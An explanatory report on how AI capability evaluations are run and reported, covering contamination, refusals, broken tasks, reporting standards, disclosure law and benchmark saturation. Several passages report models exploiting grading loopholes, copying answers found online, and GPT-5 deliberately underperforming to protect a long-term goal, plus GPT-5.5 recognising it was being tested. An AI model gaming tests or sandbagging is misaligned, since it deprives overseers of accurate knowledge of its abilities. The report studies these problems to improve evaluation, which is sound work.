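METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model exploited a loophole, for example by finding the answer instead of working it out. This is right for a claim about what a model has shown it can do, because the run doesn't show that the model could do the work. But it is a poor way to rule out a capability, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Leaving these runs out can also distort the estimate, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, if there is time.

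METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That evidence is reasonable, but less independent than a time horizon measured by METR itself would have been.

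### Contamination

Contamination can also make a score too high. It occurs when the tasks, their solutions or close variants appear in a model's training data, or when the model can find them during the test.

Contamination during a test is easier to detect, because the transcript shows what the model looked up. CAISI found that GPT-5 used answers or walkthroughs from the internet to solve Cybench challenges three times, and that o3 did so once. The effect can be larger on other benchmarks. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, cites work by the company Scale AI on models that searched the web while answering benchmark questions. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many of the benchmarks, reduced the models' performance by about 15%.

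Rerunning a test without internet access stops models from looking up the answers, but it also makes hacking tests less realistic. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that the institute now runs its coding tests offline. In hacking tests, it lets models install software and visit a short list of approved sites. Real attackers can use the whole internet for legitimate parts of the work, such as reading a program's documentation, so AISI has deliberately allowed full access in some hacking tests. Full access is better for finding out what an attacker could do, provided somebody checks the transcripts for copied solutions. A closed test is fairer for comparing models, because some may be more likely than others to search for the answer.

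Contamination from training may not show up in the transcript. Evaluators can check whether a model reproduces details of a task before working on it. A stronger check is to write new tasks of similar difficulty, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra with 20 more recent browser flaws. If the model scores lower on the new tasks, evaluators should report the new score and treat the old one as inflated. If they cannot write new tasks, they can exclude existing tasks the model appears to have memorised, though they will probably miss some.

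### Refusals and faulty tests

Refusals can make a model look weaker than it is. When a model refuses a task as the evaluator presented it, the evaluator doesn't learn whether the model could have done it. Evaluators can search for refusals with a list of common phrases or with another AI model, but they also need to read some of the failed runs, because a refusal can be subtle.

The best way to correct for refusals is to test a version of the model without its safeguards. OpenAI gave METR such a version of Sol, and developers let AISI switch off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. Evaluators without such access can calculate two scores, one counting refusals as failures and the other counting them as successes, as OpenAI did with Astra's biology questions. They should also report how many answers were refusals, because many refusals can make the gap between the two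 scores too wide to support a decision.

A broken task is one that nobody could fairly be expected to solve. Its answer key may be wrong, a file may be missing, or the instructions may leave out a requirement. Such faults are common even in well-known benchmarks. According to the trade publication R&D World, OpenAI found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it has since stopped using.

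Evaluators look for broken tasks by having skilled people attempt them and by reading the transcripts of failures, especially on tasks that every model fails. They should then repair each broken task or remove it for all models, and recalculate the scores. If 10 tasks in a set of 100 are impossible, a perfect model scores 90%, and a model that scores 85% has solved 94% of the possible tasks. Evaluators must also review successes, because a faulty task can leave its answer in a file where the model can find it. If they investigate only failures, they will remove only the faults that lower the score.

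A score can also be too low because something is wrong with the copy of the model being tested. A company that hosts a model may compress it to save money or run it with faulty settings, which makes its answers worse. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators to compare results on a few tasks with published scores before starting the full test. If there is a large unexplained gap, they should find the cause first, or they may spend their whole budget testing a damaged copy.

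### When a model knows that it is being tested

Sandbagging is harder to detect than a refusal, because a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer can look just like one that does not know the right answer. A model might sandbag if it expected a high score to have consequences that conflict with its goal. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal.

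Apollo gives a model the same questions with and without a reason to do badly. If accuracy falls only when the reason is present, the model is sandbagging. For GPT-5.5, Apollo created a situation in which a high score might lead the developer to remove the model's knowledge or block its release. In the main test, the model had an incentive to score below 50%, but it answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. It also scored 100% on both versions of a second test. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that did not sandbag on any of these tasks.

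The model's written reasoning made the result less reassuring. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that 52% of the samples in the main test showed moderate or stronger signs that the model thought its alignment (here, its honesty and obedience) was being tested. Some samples explicitly called it a test of sandbagging. When Apollo removed the incentive to do badly, the figure was 0%.

GPT-5.5 could not have scored 99.6% without knowing the material, so its correct answers are still good evidence of its knowledge. But because it recognised the test as a check for sandbagging, the result is weaker evidence that it would answer honestly in a test it did not recognise as one. It may have answered correctly because it does not sandbag, or because it realised that Apollo was checking for sandbagging. The result is therefore only modest evidence that the model's low scores on other tests reflect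 a real lack of ability.

A model that mentions being tested less often may be less aware of it, or its awareness may just be harder for evaluators to see. Apollo gave this warning about GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the trade site Forkast. Even when researchers can read a model's reasoning, it may be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that one experimental model reasoned about its tests in such elaborate ways that staff struggled to say whether it thought it was in an alignment evaluation.

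Rescoring cannot correct for sandbagging because nobody knows which wrong answers were deliberate. Evaluators can report how often the model showed awareness of being tested, and whether its accuracy changed when it had a reason to do badly. If accuracy did fall, they should use the higher score as the estimate of ability and treat low scores on related tests as inconclusive. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging, and safety margins that allow for the limits of the assessment (Apollo Research, 2026).

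### Which successes count towards a lower bound

A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if it excludes successes that came from reward hacking or contamination. Suppose a model passes 90 of 100 hacking tasks, but reviewers find that it exploited the grading program in five of them and copied a published solution in three others. The lower bound is then 82 tasks, not 90. The model's ability may be higher, because four of its ten failures were refusals and two were on broken tasks.

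The same review leaves 12 tasks undecided, because the model cheated on eight and refused four but might have been able to solve them. It could therefore have been capable of solving anywhere from 82 to 94 of the 98 working tasks. The four tasks it failed are evidence of a limit only if the model was trying and had a large enough budget. A claim about other tasks of the same kind would also need a margin for sampling error, which could put the success rate below the 82 out of 98 that the model solved fairly.

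## What must a report say for its results to be usable?

A reader who knows only that a model scored 90% cannot make any of these corrections. They need to know which of the 90 successes the reviewers rejected, and why, to learn that 82 were genuine. They also need the number of refusals and broken tasks, and the budget for each attempt, to judge the ten failures. Only the evaluator has this information, so the report has to include it.

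Developers publish most of their results in model reports, also called system cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, argue that these reports often omit basic details of method. Some use a substantially changed version of a published benchmark without clearly explaining the changes. The paper proposes STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the test and its grading, elicitation, results, baselines (usually human scores) and interpretation.

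Version 1 of STREAM covers only benchmarks in chemistry and biology, although McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to hacking or AI self-improvement would be fairly simple. STREAM rates the reporting, not the test, so a poor test can get full marks if the developer describes it clearly.

### What the standards have in common

Several other bodies have published guidance since. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented draft voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026, with sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. OpenAI issued its advice for outside evaluators in May. In July the International Network completed a practice document that builds on the NIST draft. Canada's AI Safety Institute gave its advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the government department that houses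 the institute.

| | STREAM | OpenAI | International Network | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The threat, and which results would rule the capability in or out | Whether the test is about capability, safeguards or a comparison | The purpose, and a precise definition of what the test measures | The purpose, and the kind of use it represents |
| Tasks | Number, type, scoring and one example | Enough detail to show which skills they test | Subject, difficulty, format and quality | Origin, date, language, and whether they are public |
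| System tested | Exact version and active safeguards | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | Version, hosting company, settings and safeguards | Version, settings and prompts |
| Budget | No separate item | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost | Reasoning effort and number of attempts | No separate item |
| Elicitation | Techniques, in detail | Harness choices, and how well they fit the claim | Every setting tried, including those rejected | Part of the general account of method |
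| Baselines | Human scores, or a reason for having none | Not on its list | Human or AI scores, depending on the purpose | How other models scored |
| Uncertainty | Margin of error and number of runs | Not on its list | Standard errors or intervals | Confidence intervals in almost every case |
| Validity checks | Quality control of the grading | Reward hacking, contamination, refusals, sandbagging and awareness of being tested | Cheating, awareness of being tested, bugs and damaged copies | Human checks on automatic grading |

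A report should first state the claim its results are meant to support, because that claim determines what else the report needs. For a claim about what a model can do, OpenAI recommends the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. For a comparison between models, it accepts either one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance. If an evaluator builds a separate harness for each model, the results compare combinations of model and harness, and the report should say so. Developers often leave the claim out. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that model releases can give a benchmark's name and score without specifying what the benchmark is meant to measure.

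In an example from the Canadian institute, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. The simple formula for the standard error would give about 76% to 90%, so a report should name its method. If two models answered the same questions, the report should also give the results for each question, because comparing the models question by question can sometimes detect a difference that is not apparent from their separate intervals.

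### Where the standards differ

OpenAI's list suits agents that work for hours, where the harness and token budget can decide the result. It leaves out human baselines and margins of error, which STREAM includes, so a developer who followed only OpenAI's list could publish a score from 20 tasks without mentioning how uncertain it was. STREAM has no separate line for the token budget or reward hacking, probably because its first version was for benchmarks that mostly consist of questions and answers. A report on a long hacking test needs the items from both lists.

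The International Network emphasizes record-keeping more. It says evaluators should record every change they make during elicitation, why they made it and how it affected the score, and keep full transcripts, including those of any AI model that graded the answers. Readers can then see whether the final setup was a fair choice or just the one that produced the most convenient score.

The Network also suggests using 70% to 80% of a benchmark's tasks for tuning and saving the other 20% to 30% for the reported score. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the reported score might then come from only 25, and if a model solved about half of them, its score would have a standard error of ten percentage points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tasks matters more. For small benchmarks, evaluators would often do better to tune on fewer tasks or write additional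 ones.

STREAM has five criteria for interpreting results, a topic outside the scope of the Network's document. Under these criteria, a developer should connect its conclusion to the evidence, say what would prove it wrong, and predict how well models will do in the near future. It should also report any notable disagreement over the results and how long its staff had to interpret them before release. The time matters because a conclusion reached after two days of studying thousands of transcripts deserves less confidence than one reached after a month.

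The Canadian institute also says evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, including their relationship with the developer. Neither STREAM's checklist nor OpenAI's list includes this. Disclosure matters even when the developer's help is useful. OpenAI, for example, gives outside evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models. This makes them less likely to underestimate the models' capabilities, but a reader would still want to know how much of the test setup came from OpenAI.

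Some kinds of test still have no settled standard. The Network's document excludes agentic tests, although UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) said further guidance would give them particular attention. Guidance on uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help, is also unfinished. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for superintelligence, is a first draft open for comment from November 24, 2026, to February 22, 2027. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) has a part on reporting, but it covers how models tend to act, not what they can do.

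### How three model reports compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to grade three reports from the spring of 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models are now out of date, and the reports predate STREAM. The reports were among the most detailed of their time, since some other companies had published too little to grade or nothing at all.

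Two people independently graded most tests, then all three authors resolved any disagreements and invited the companies to object. The authors had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that some of the grading was subjective.

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight were met fully. Individual tests met fewer. The best-described tests in the o3 report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, and those in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. No test in the Gemini report met more than five of 19. Much of the missing information was therefore of a kind that at least one competitor had already published.

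The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, not with humans, so readers could tell that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three of six tests and possibly level on the other three. One comparison was biased in the model's favor because the experts had answered a harder version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory procedures, than the model did. Even so, it is much more alarming to learn that a model is as good as experts than that it is better than the last Gemini.

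OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for the virology test but left out the confidence intervals that Google had included. OpenAI's report also did not explain the effect of using an easy format. OpenAI gave o3 multiple-choice questions with a single correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report might have concluded that its models had stopped improving at virology, when the easy format had probably hidden the improvement.

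SecureBio recommended the harder format only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed the advice. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might affect the comparison, as it did for another test it had changed from multiple choice to open answers.

Anthropic's report covered a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example question. Readers could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning, or how detailed an answer had to be. One example, with the dangerous parts removed, would have cleared up much of this. A test this small also needs a margin of error, because each question is worth three percentage points and the standard error of a score near 50% would be almost nine points.

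Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or specific conditions that would show its conclusions to be wrong. The missing elicitation details are probably the most serious gap. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak elicitation, and so cannot judge a claim that the model lacks a capability.

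### A report from 2026

OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra is better on several of these points. It gives numerical warning thresholds for the biology tests and says where those thresholds came from, so a reader can see which scores would have counted against the conclusion that Astra was below the Critical level. Its description of the hacking-test setup is much closer to a usable account of elicitation than a benchmark name and a score would be.

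The company also showed how refusals affected a biology score and disclosed that it had changed the ExploitBench scoring. The o3 report lacked this kind of warning for the virology test.

The weakest part is the step from scores to conclusion. To judge whether Astra's near miss on the altered-virus test supports placing it below the Critical level, a reader would need the margin of error, the number of runs and some evidence that further elicitation had stopped raising the score. STREAM's criterion on what would prove a conclusion wrong also requires more than a warning mark. It includes whether the developer registered the conditions in advance, because a company that sets its mark after seeing the scores can always set it above them.

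### One score, rewritten

Suppose a developer reports, "Model B scored 60% on our hacking benchmark." A usable version of this result might read as follows, with the most important words in bold.

> Model B solved **at least** 72 of 120 hacking tasks (60%, 95% interval 51% to 68%). It made one attempt at each task, using version 3 of our harness and **no more than 20 million tokens**. **The score was still rising at that limit.** Reviewers rejected three other apparent successes as reward hacking and found no refusals or broken tasks. The previous model, Model A, solved 42 (35%) **of the same tasks, with the same harness, limit and grading**.

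The words "at least", the token limit and the sentence about the rising score show that this result is a lower bound. The interval allows only for luck in the choice of tasks. A better harness or more tokens could raise the score well above the top of the interval, 68%, so that figure is not an upper limit on the model's ability, though a reader could easily mistake it for one.

The phrase beginning "On the same tasks" makes the result a comparison. The 25-point gap has a 95% interval of about 13 to 37 points, so Model B is clearly better under these conditions. If the two models had used different harnesses, readers could not tell from the same numbers how much of the improvement came from the model.

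No rewording could turn a score of 60% that is still rising into a rule-out. That would need a different result, such as this one:

> Model B solved none of the five attack tasks in 60 attempts at each. Outside specialists judged all five easier than the attack described in our threshold. Attempts made no further partial progress after 8 million tokens, although each continued to 40 million. A second harness did no better. Reviewers found no refusals, broken tasks or signs of sandbagging. Under these conditions, the model's success rate on any one of these tasks is probably below 5%. We will withdraw our conclusion if anyone solves one of the tasks with Model B.

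The words in bold rule out the other likely explanations for the failures and put a limit on the success rate. The last sentence gives other people a way to prove the developer wrong. Even this result would not rule out that an attacker who keeps trying could succeed, so the developer would also have to say how many attempts it expects an attacker to make, or run many more attempts itself.

### What to keep back

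Evaluators have good reasons not to publish everything. A biology test may contain accurate instructions for a dangerous procedure, and a full account of a successful attack on a model's safeguards would help others repeat it. Publishing a result can also draw attention to a threat that few people had considered. Even harmless questions may become less useful for testing later models if those models are trained on them.

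For this last reason, ISED recommends keeping part of every benchmark private. Evaluators can then compare a model's scores on the private and published parts. The private part has to be large, because developers can use published questions to generate many similar ones for training.

These reasons justify withholding particular details, but not the number of tasks, the token budget or the margin of error. A developer can still show the withheld details to a smaller audience. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* proposes three levels of disclosure for biology tests, based on discussions among the Forum's member companies and other experts.

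| Who receives the information | What it includes |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general method, models tested, an example task, main findings, human scores and limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full descriptions of the threat, detailed methods and results, and a general account of elicitation |
| The developer and others who need the information to deal with the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test questions |

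Information about a weakness can go to a wider audience once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

The main dispute is over how much to publish about elicitation. Many of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their techniques, but too few agreed for the Forum to put them in the public tier. The Forum suggests that developers could instead publish their general approach, such as the use of tools, or the number of hours staff spent on elicitation. This would help, but readers also need to know the token budget and whether the score was still rising at that budget, and publishing these details would not help anyone make a weapon.

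How much a developer discloses can also depend on the result. If a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some of the experts argued for more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability. That seems right, because a failed attempt gives an attacker much less to copy than a successful one, and outsiders need the details to check whether the developer tried hard enough.

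A rule that depends on the result could also let a developer use safety as an excuse to hide embarrassing findings. To prevent this, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print a statement from that body in the model report. The public would still have to trust the outside body, but would not have to rely on the developer alone. When Reed and colleagues graded the 2025 reports, they counted a withheld detail as disclosed if the report included such a statement.

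### What the law requires

Laws and official codes can require a developer to publish information, to report it to an authority, or both. Publication lets outside researchers look for mistakes. A confidential report can include hazardous details, but only officials can check it. The main rules in December 2026 were as follows.

| Rule | Status | What developers must publish | What they must report to an authority |
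|---|---|---|---|
| Safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that sign it | Summaries of their safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Full model reports and serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of risk assessments for models used inside the company |
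| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Critical safety incidents |

The EU Code has the most extensive requirements for the tests themselves. The International Network notes that the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The result must reflect the ability being tested and not a flaw in the test, it must hold under real conditions, and other people must be able to reproduce it. A developer can hardly demonstrate any of these without recording the harness, settings and budget. But the full model report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

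California and New York require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The two states' requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports are identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

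Such a summary contains far less than STREAM or OpenAI's list calls for. A developer could probably comply by saying that it had tested a model for help with biological weapons, found the risk acceptable and used one outside evaluator. It would not have to give the number of tasks, the token budget or the margin of error. SB 53 also allows developers to remove information from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

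Incident reports have tighter deadlines. California allows 15 days in most cases. New York will allow 72 hours, and its public-records law will not cover the reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Reportable incidents include theft of a model or loss of control over one, if it leads to death or injury. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fines under the New York law at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

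These incident rules do little to expose a badly run evaluation. A developer that stops its tests too early and wrongly concludes that a model is safe does not yet have an incident to report. Outsiders would have to find the mistake in the published transparency report, which need not include the details that would reveal it.

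## When is a benchmark saturated, and why does it happen?

Readers can learn little from a score on a saturated benchmark, even if the developer discloses everything on these checklists. Researchers disagree about where saturation begins, and the number of benchmarks they count as saturated depends heavily on the definition they choose.

Under one definition, a benchmark is saturated when models reach human scores. This is easy to explain, but it can count a test as saturated while it is still useful. If experts average 70% and two models score 75% and 95%, the test counts as saturated even though it clearly separates the two models. The definition also requires reliable human scores, which are often missing.

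San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, call a benchmark saturated when scores come so close to the maximum that further gains reveal little about capability. Their examples include MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The highest achievable score can be hard to determine. The paper cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU questions, so a model that gave the true answer to every question might score only about 93.5%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* allows for such errors by defining saturation as passing every task that can be solved.

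A third definition, from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), is that a benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the top models. The differences between those models' scores must be small enough to be due to chance, and the scores must be close to the benchmark's ceiling.

### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated if the top models cluster well below the ceiling. Suppose the five best models all score between 38% and 40%. The test can't rank them, but it still has many tasks that none of them can solve, so a much stronger model would score clearly higher, which it couldn't do on a saturated test.

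Stagnation can end suddenly. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI as an example. Models were stuck on this set of visual puzzles until a new kind of model made progress.

Scores can also plateau because of problems with the test. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grading rejected answers such as 96.12 because the answer key listed 96.124991, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and used a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

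### How the saturation index works

Akhtar and colleagues turn their definition of saturation into a number between 0 and 1. They compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores on a benchmark with the gap that chance could produce.

To estimate the effect of luck, they use the usual standard error with one change. Where the formula calls for the number of test items, n, they put its square root. With s₁ as the best score and s₅ as the fifth best, the standard error of the difference is

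SE = √((s₁ × (1 − s₁) + s₅ × (1 − s₅)) ÷ √n).

They divide the gap by this figure to get the normalised range, R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE.

A small R means that the models are close together compared with the noise in the test. The saturation index is then

S = exp(−R²).

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap between their scores grows, S falls quickly towards 0. The study calls saturation high when S is at least 0.7, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors, and very high when S is at least 0.9.

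For example, the best model might score 95% on a 400-item benchmark and the fifth-best 90%. Using the square root of the number of items, 20, the standard error is √((0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 20), or 0.083. R is then 0.05 ÷ 0.083, about 0.60, and S is about 0.70, on the border of high saturation. Using all 400 items with the same models and answers, the standard error is only 0.0185, so R rises to 2.7 and S falls below 0.001, which is very low saturation on the study's scale.

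The authors reduced the sample size because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full item counts, the largest benchmarks would look unsaturated even if their top models scored almost the same. That justifies some adjustment, but this one is severe. It treats the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam as 50, so a gap of 11.4 percentage points between the first and fifth models is only 1.2 standard errors. The authors' test requires 1.96, so those models would count as statistically alike.

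The study gives detailed figures for five benchmarks. The last column below applies the same formula with the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | S with reduced size | S with full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.92 | 0.14 |
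| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Below 0.001 |

The benchmarks are in the same order in both columns, but their labels change a lot. Across all 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same band at the full size. The two rankings still agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.92.

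Using the full size would not be enough to fix the index, because the bands would also need new limits. On Math-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which almost anyone would call saturated, yet S falls to 0.14 with the full size. The highest and lowest of five scores also differ by chance. If five equally good models took a test, R would average about 1.6 with the full size, and an R of 1.6 gives an S of less than 0.1.

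LiveBench has the highest index, S, in the table, even though its top models scored only about 79%, which makes it stagnated by the study's own definition. The index uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so the leading model always counts as being at the ceiling. In practice, S measures how closely scores cluster and cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

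Akhtar and colleagues selected text-based benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 reports by major developers, then added others to cover more languages and formats. On their index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high band.

"Nearly half" therefore depends on one particular setting. Using the full test sizes would lower S for every benchmark, so the count would be at most 29 and probably much lower. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) used a different rule. It compared the top model with the median model on 56 benchmarks and excluded only four because the gap was too small. The two studies used different sets of benchmarks, but the rule explains much of the difference in their results, since a test on which the top five models tie may still separate them from an average model.

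The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) interprets the result of 29 as evidence that top scores are bunching together, which makes small differences between models less meaningful. This interpretation seems right. The study provides better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated. Many of its scores come from models released in 2025, so some benchmarks that were unsaturated then may have become saturated since.

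When all the properties were analysed together, age and test size had the most consistent links with saturation. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own. The study also compared benchmarks of different ages at one point in time rather than following each one as it aged, so it offers only modest evidence that age itself causes saturation.

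Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because of how the index is calculated. A larger n shrinks the standard error, which raises R and lowers S even if every score stays the same. Using more items is still good advice, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

The study found no benefit from keeping test questions private and concludes that privacy alone does not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of public benchmarks saturate and privacy halved that rate, the expected number of saturated benchmarks among those four would fall from two to one, a change too small to detect. Private questions are still worth having because they guard against contamination, even if the top scores bunch together just as quickly.

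The evidence on question format is stronger because the groups are larger. The 31 benchmarks with open answers were about as saturated as the 28 with fixed choices. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant to saturation than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were somewhat less saturated than others of a similar age.

### Why top scores bunch together

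The best explanation for a saturated test is that models have mastered the skill it measures. If a test of school arithmetic is fair and complete, and every leading model answers nearly every question correctly, the test has served its purpose.

Scores can also bunch together because developers keep optimizing for the same benchmark. They choose training data, prompts and harnesses that raise the score, and each new model builds on what worked for the last. Some of this work improves the skill in general, while some improves only performance on that benchmark. Contamination can raise scores further.

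A test with too few items will fail to separate models that really differ. Readers often cannot tell when this has happened. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Finally, faulty items can stop good models from scoring higher. All four causes can produce the same plateau in top leaderboard scores, so evaluators have to examine the tasks and answers to tell the causes apart.

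### The case of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI did this for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In each task, a model gets a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it was before the fix, and has to repair the code without seeing the tests used to grade the repair. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many unfair tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 for the Verified version.

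OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why that was not enough. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in about 82 of them.

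Most of these faults made the tests too strict. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem report never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that their problem reports didn't mention.

If nobody could fairly solve those 82 tasks, a perfect programmer would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best model, at 80.9%, would have been only 2.7 points below the highest fair score, although it appeared to have 19 points left to gain.

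Yet some models have since scored well above 83.6%. Paul's *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* cites a score of 93.9%, which would require passing at least about 50 of the 82 faulty tasks. Some of those tasks may have been very hard rather than impossible. Models had probably also been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning recalled a detail from the project's release notes that the hidden tests required.

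To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns for each. All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Faulty tests held scores down while contamination pushed them up, so neither the plateau nor the later gains reliably measured programming skill.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that an incomplete repair could pass. According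 to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Outside reviewers had underestimated the faults in SWE-bench Verified too. The research group Epoch AI had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI found faults in 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even though it audited only the tasks that o3 often failed. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

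### Is the test still valid for this model?

Many developers respond to saturation by looking for a harder test. In *Measuring the Ruler*, Schmon argues that they should also ask what saturation reveals about the old one. He holds that a benchmark supports claims about a skill only for systems on which somebody has checked the link between score and skill, and that this link can differ between systems trained and tuned differently.

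Suppose two models both score 80% on SWE-bench Verified. One has never seen the projects that the tasks come from, and the other has trained on their code and release notes. The score is good evidence that the first model can repair unfamiliar software, but much weaker evidence that the second can. When several heavily tuned models reach top scores together, they may all have the skill, or the test may have stopped measuring it for models like them. Schmon proposes that benchmark papers include a Validity Transfer Report, a short statement of the assumptions that link the score to the skill.

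His argument is persuasive, but evaluators can't tell from saturation alone which explanation is right. They need other evidence, such as results on new tasks. Paul reports that top scores fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, while the models stayed in the same order. The Pro tasks are longer and many are broken, so the drop doesn't prove that the higher score was inflated. But the stable order shows that a benchmark can still rank models correctly even when its scores are no longer a good guide to their performance elsewhere.

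### What a saturated test is still good for

A fair test that every leading model passes can no longer rank them, but passing it is still good evidence that they have the skill. The test may also distinguish among smaller or older models that score well below the ceiling.

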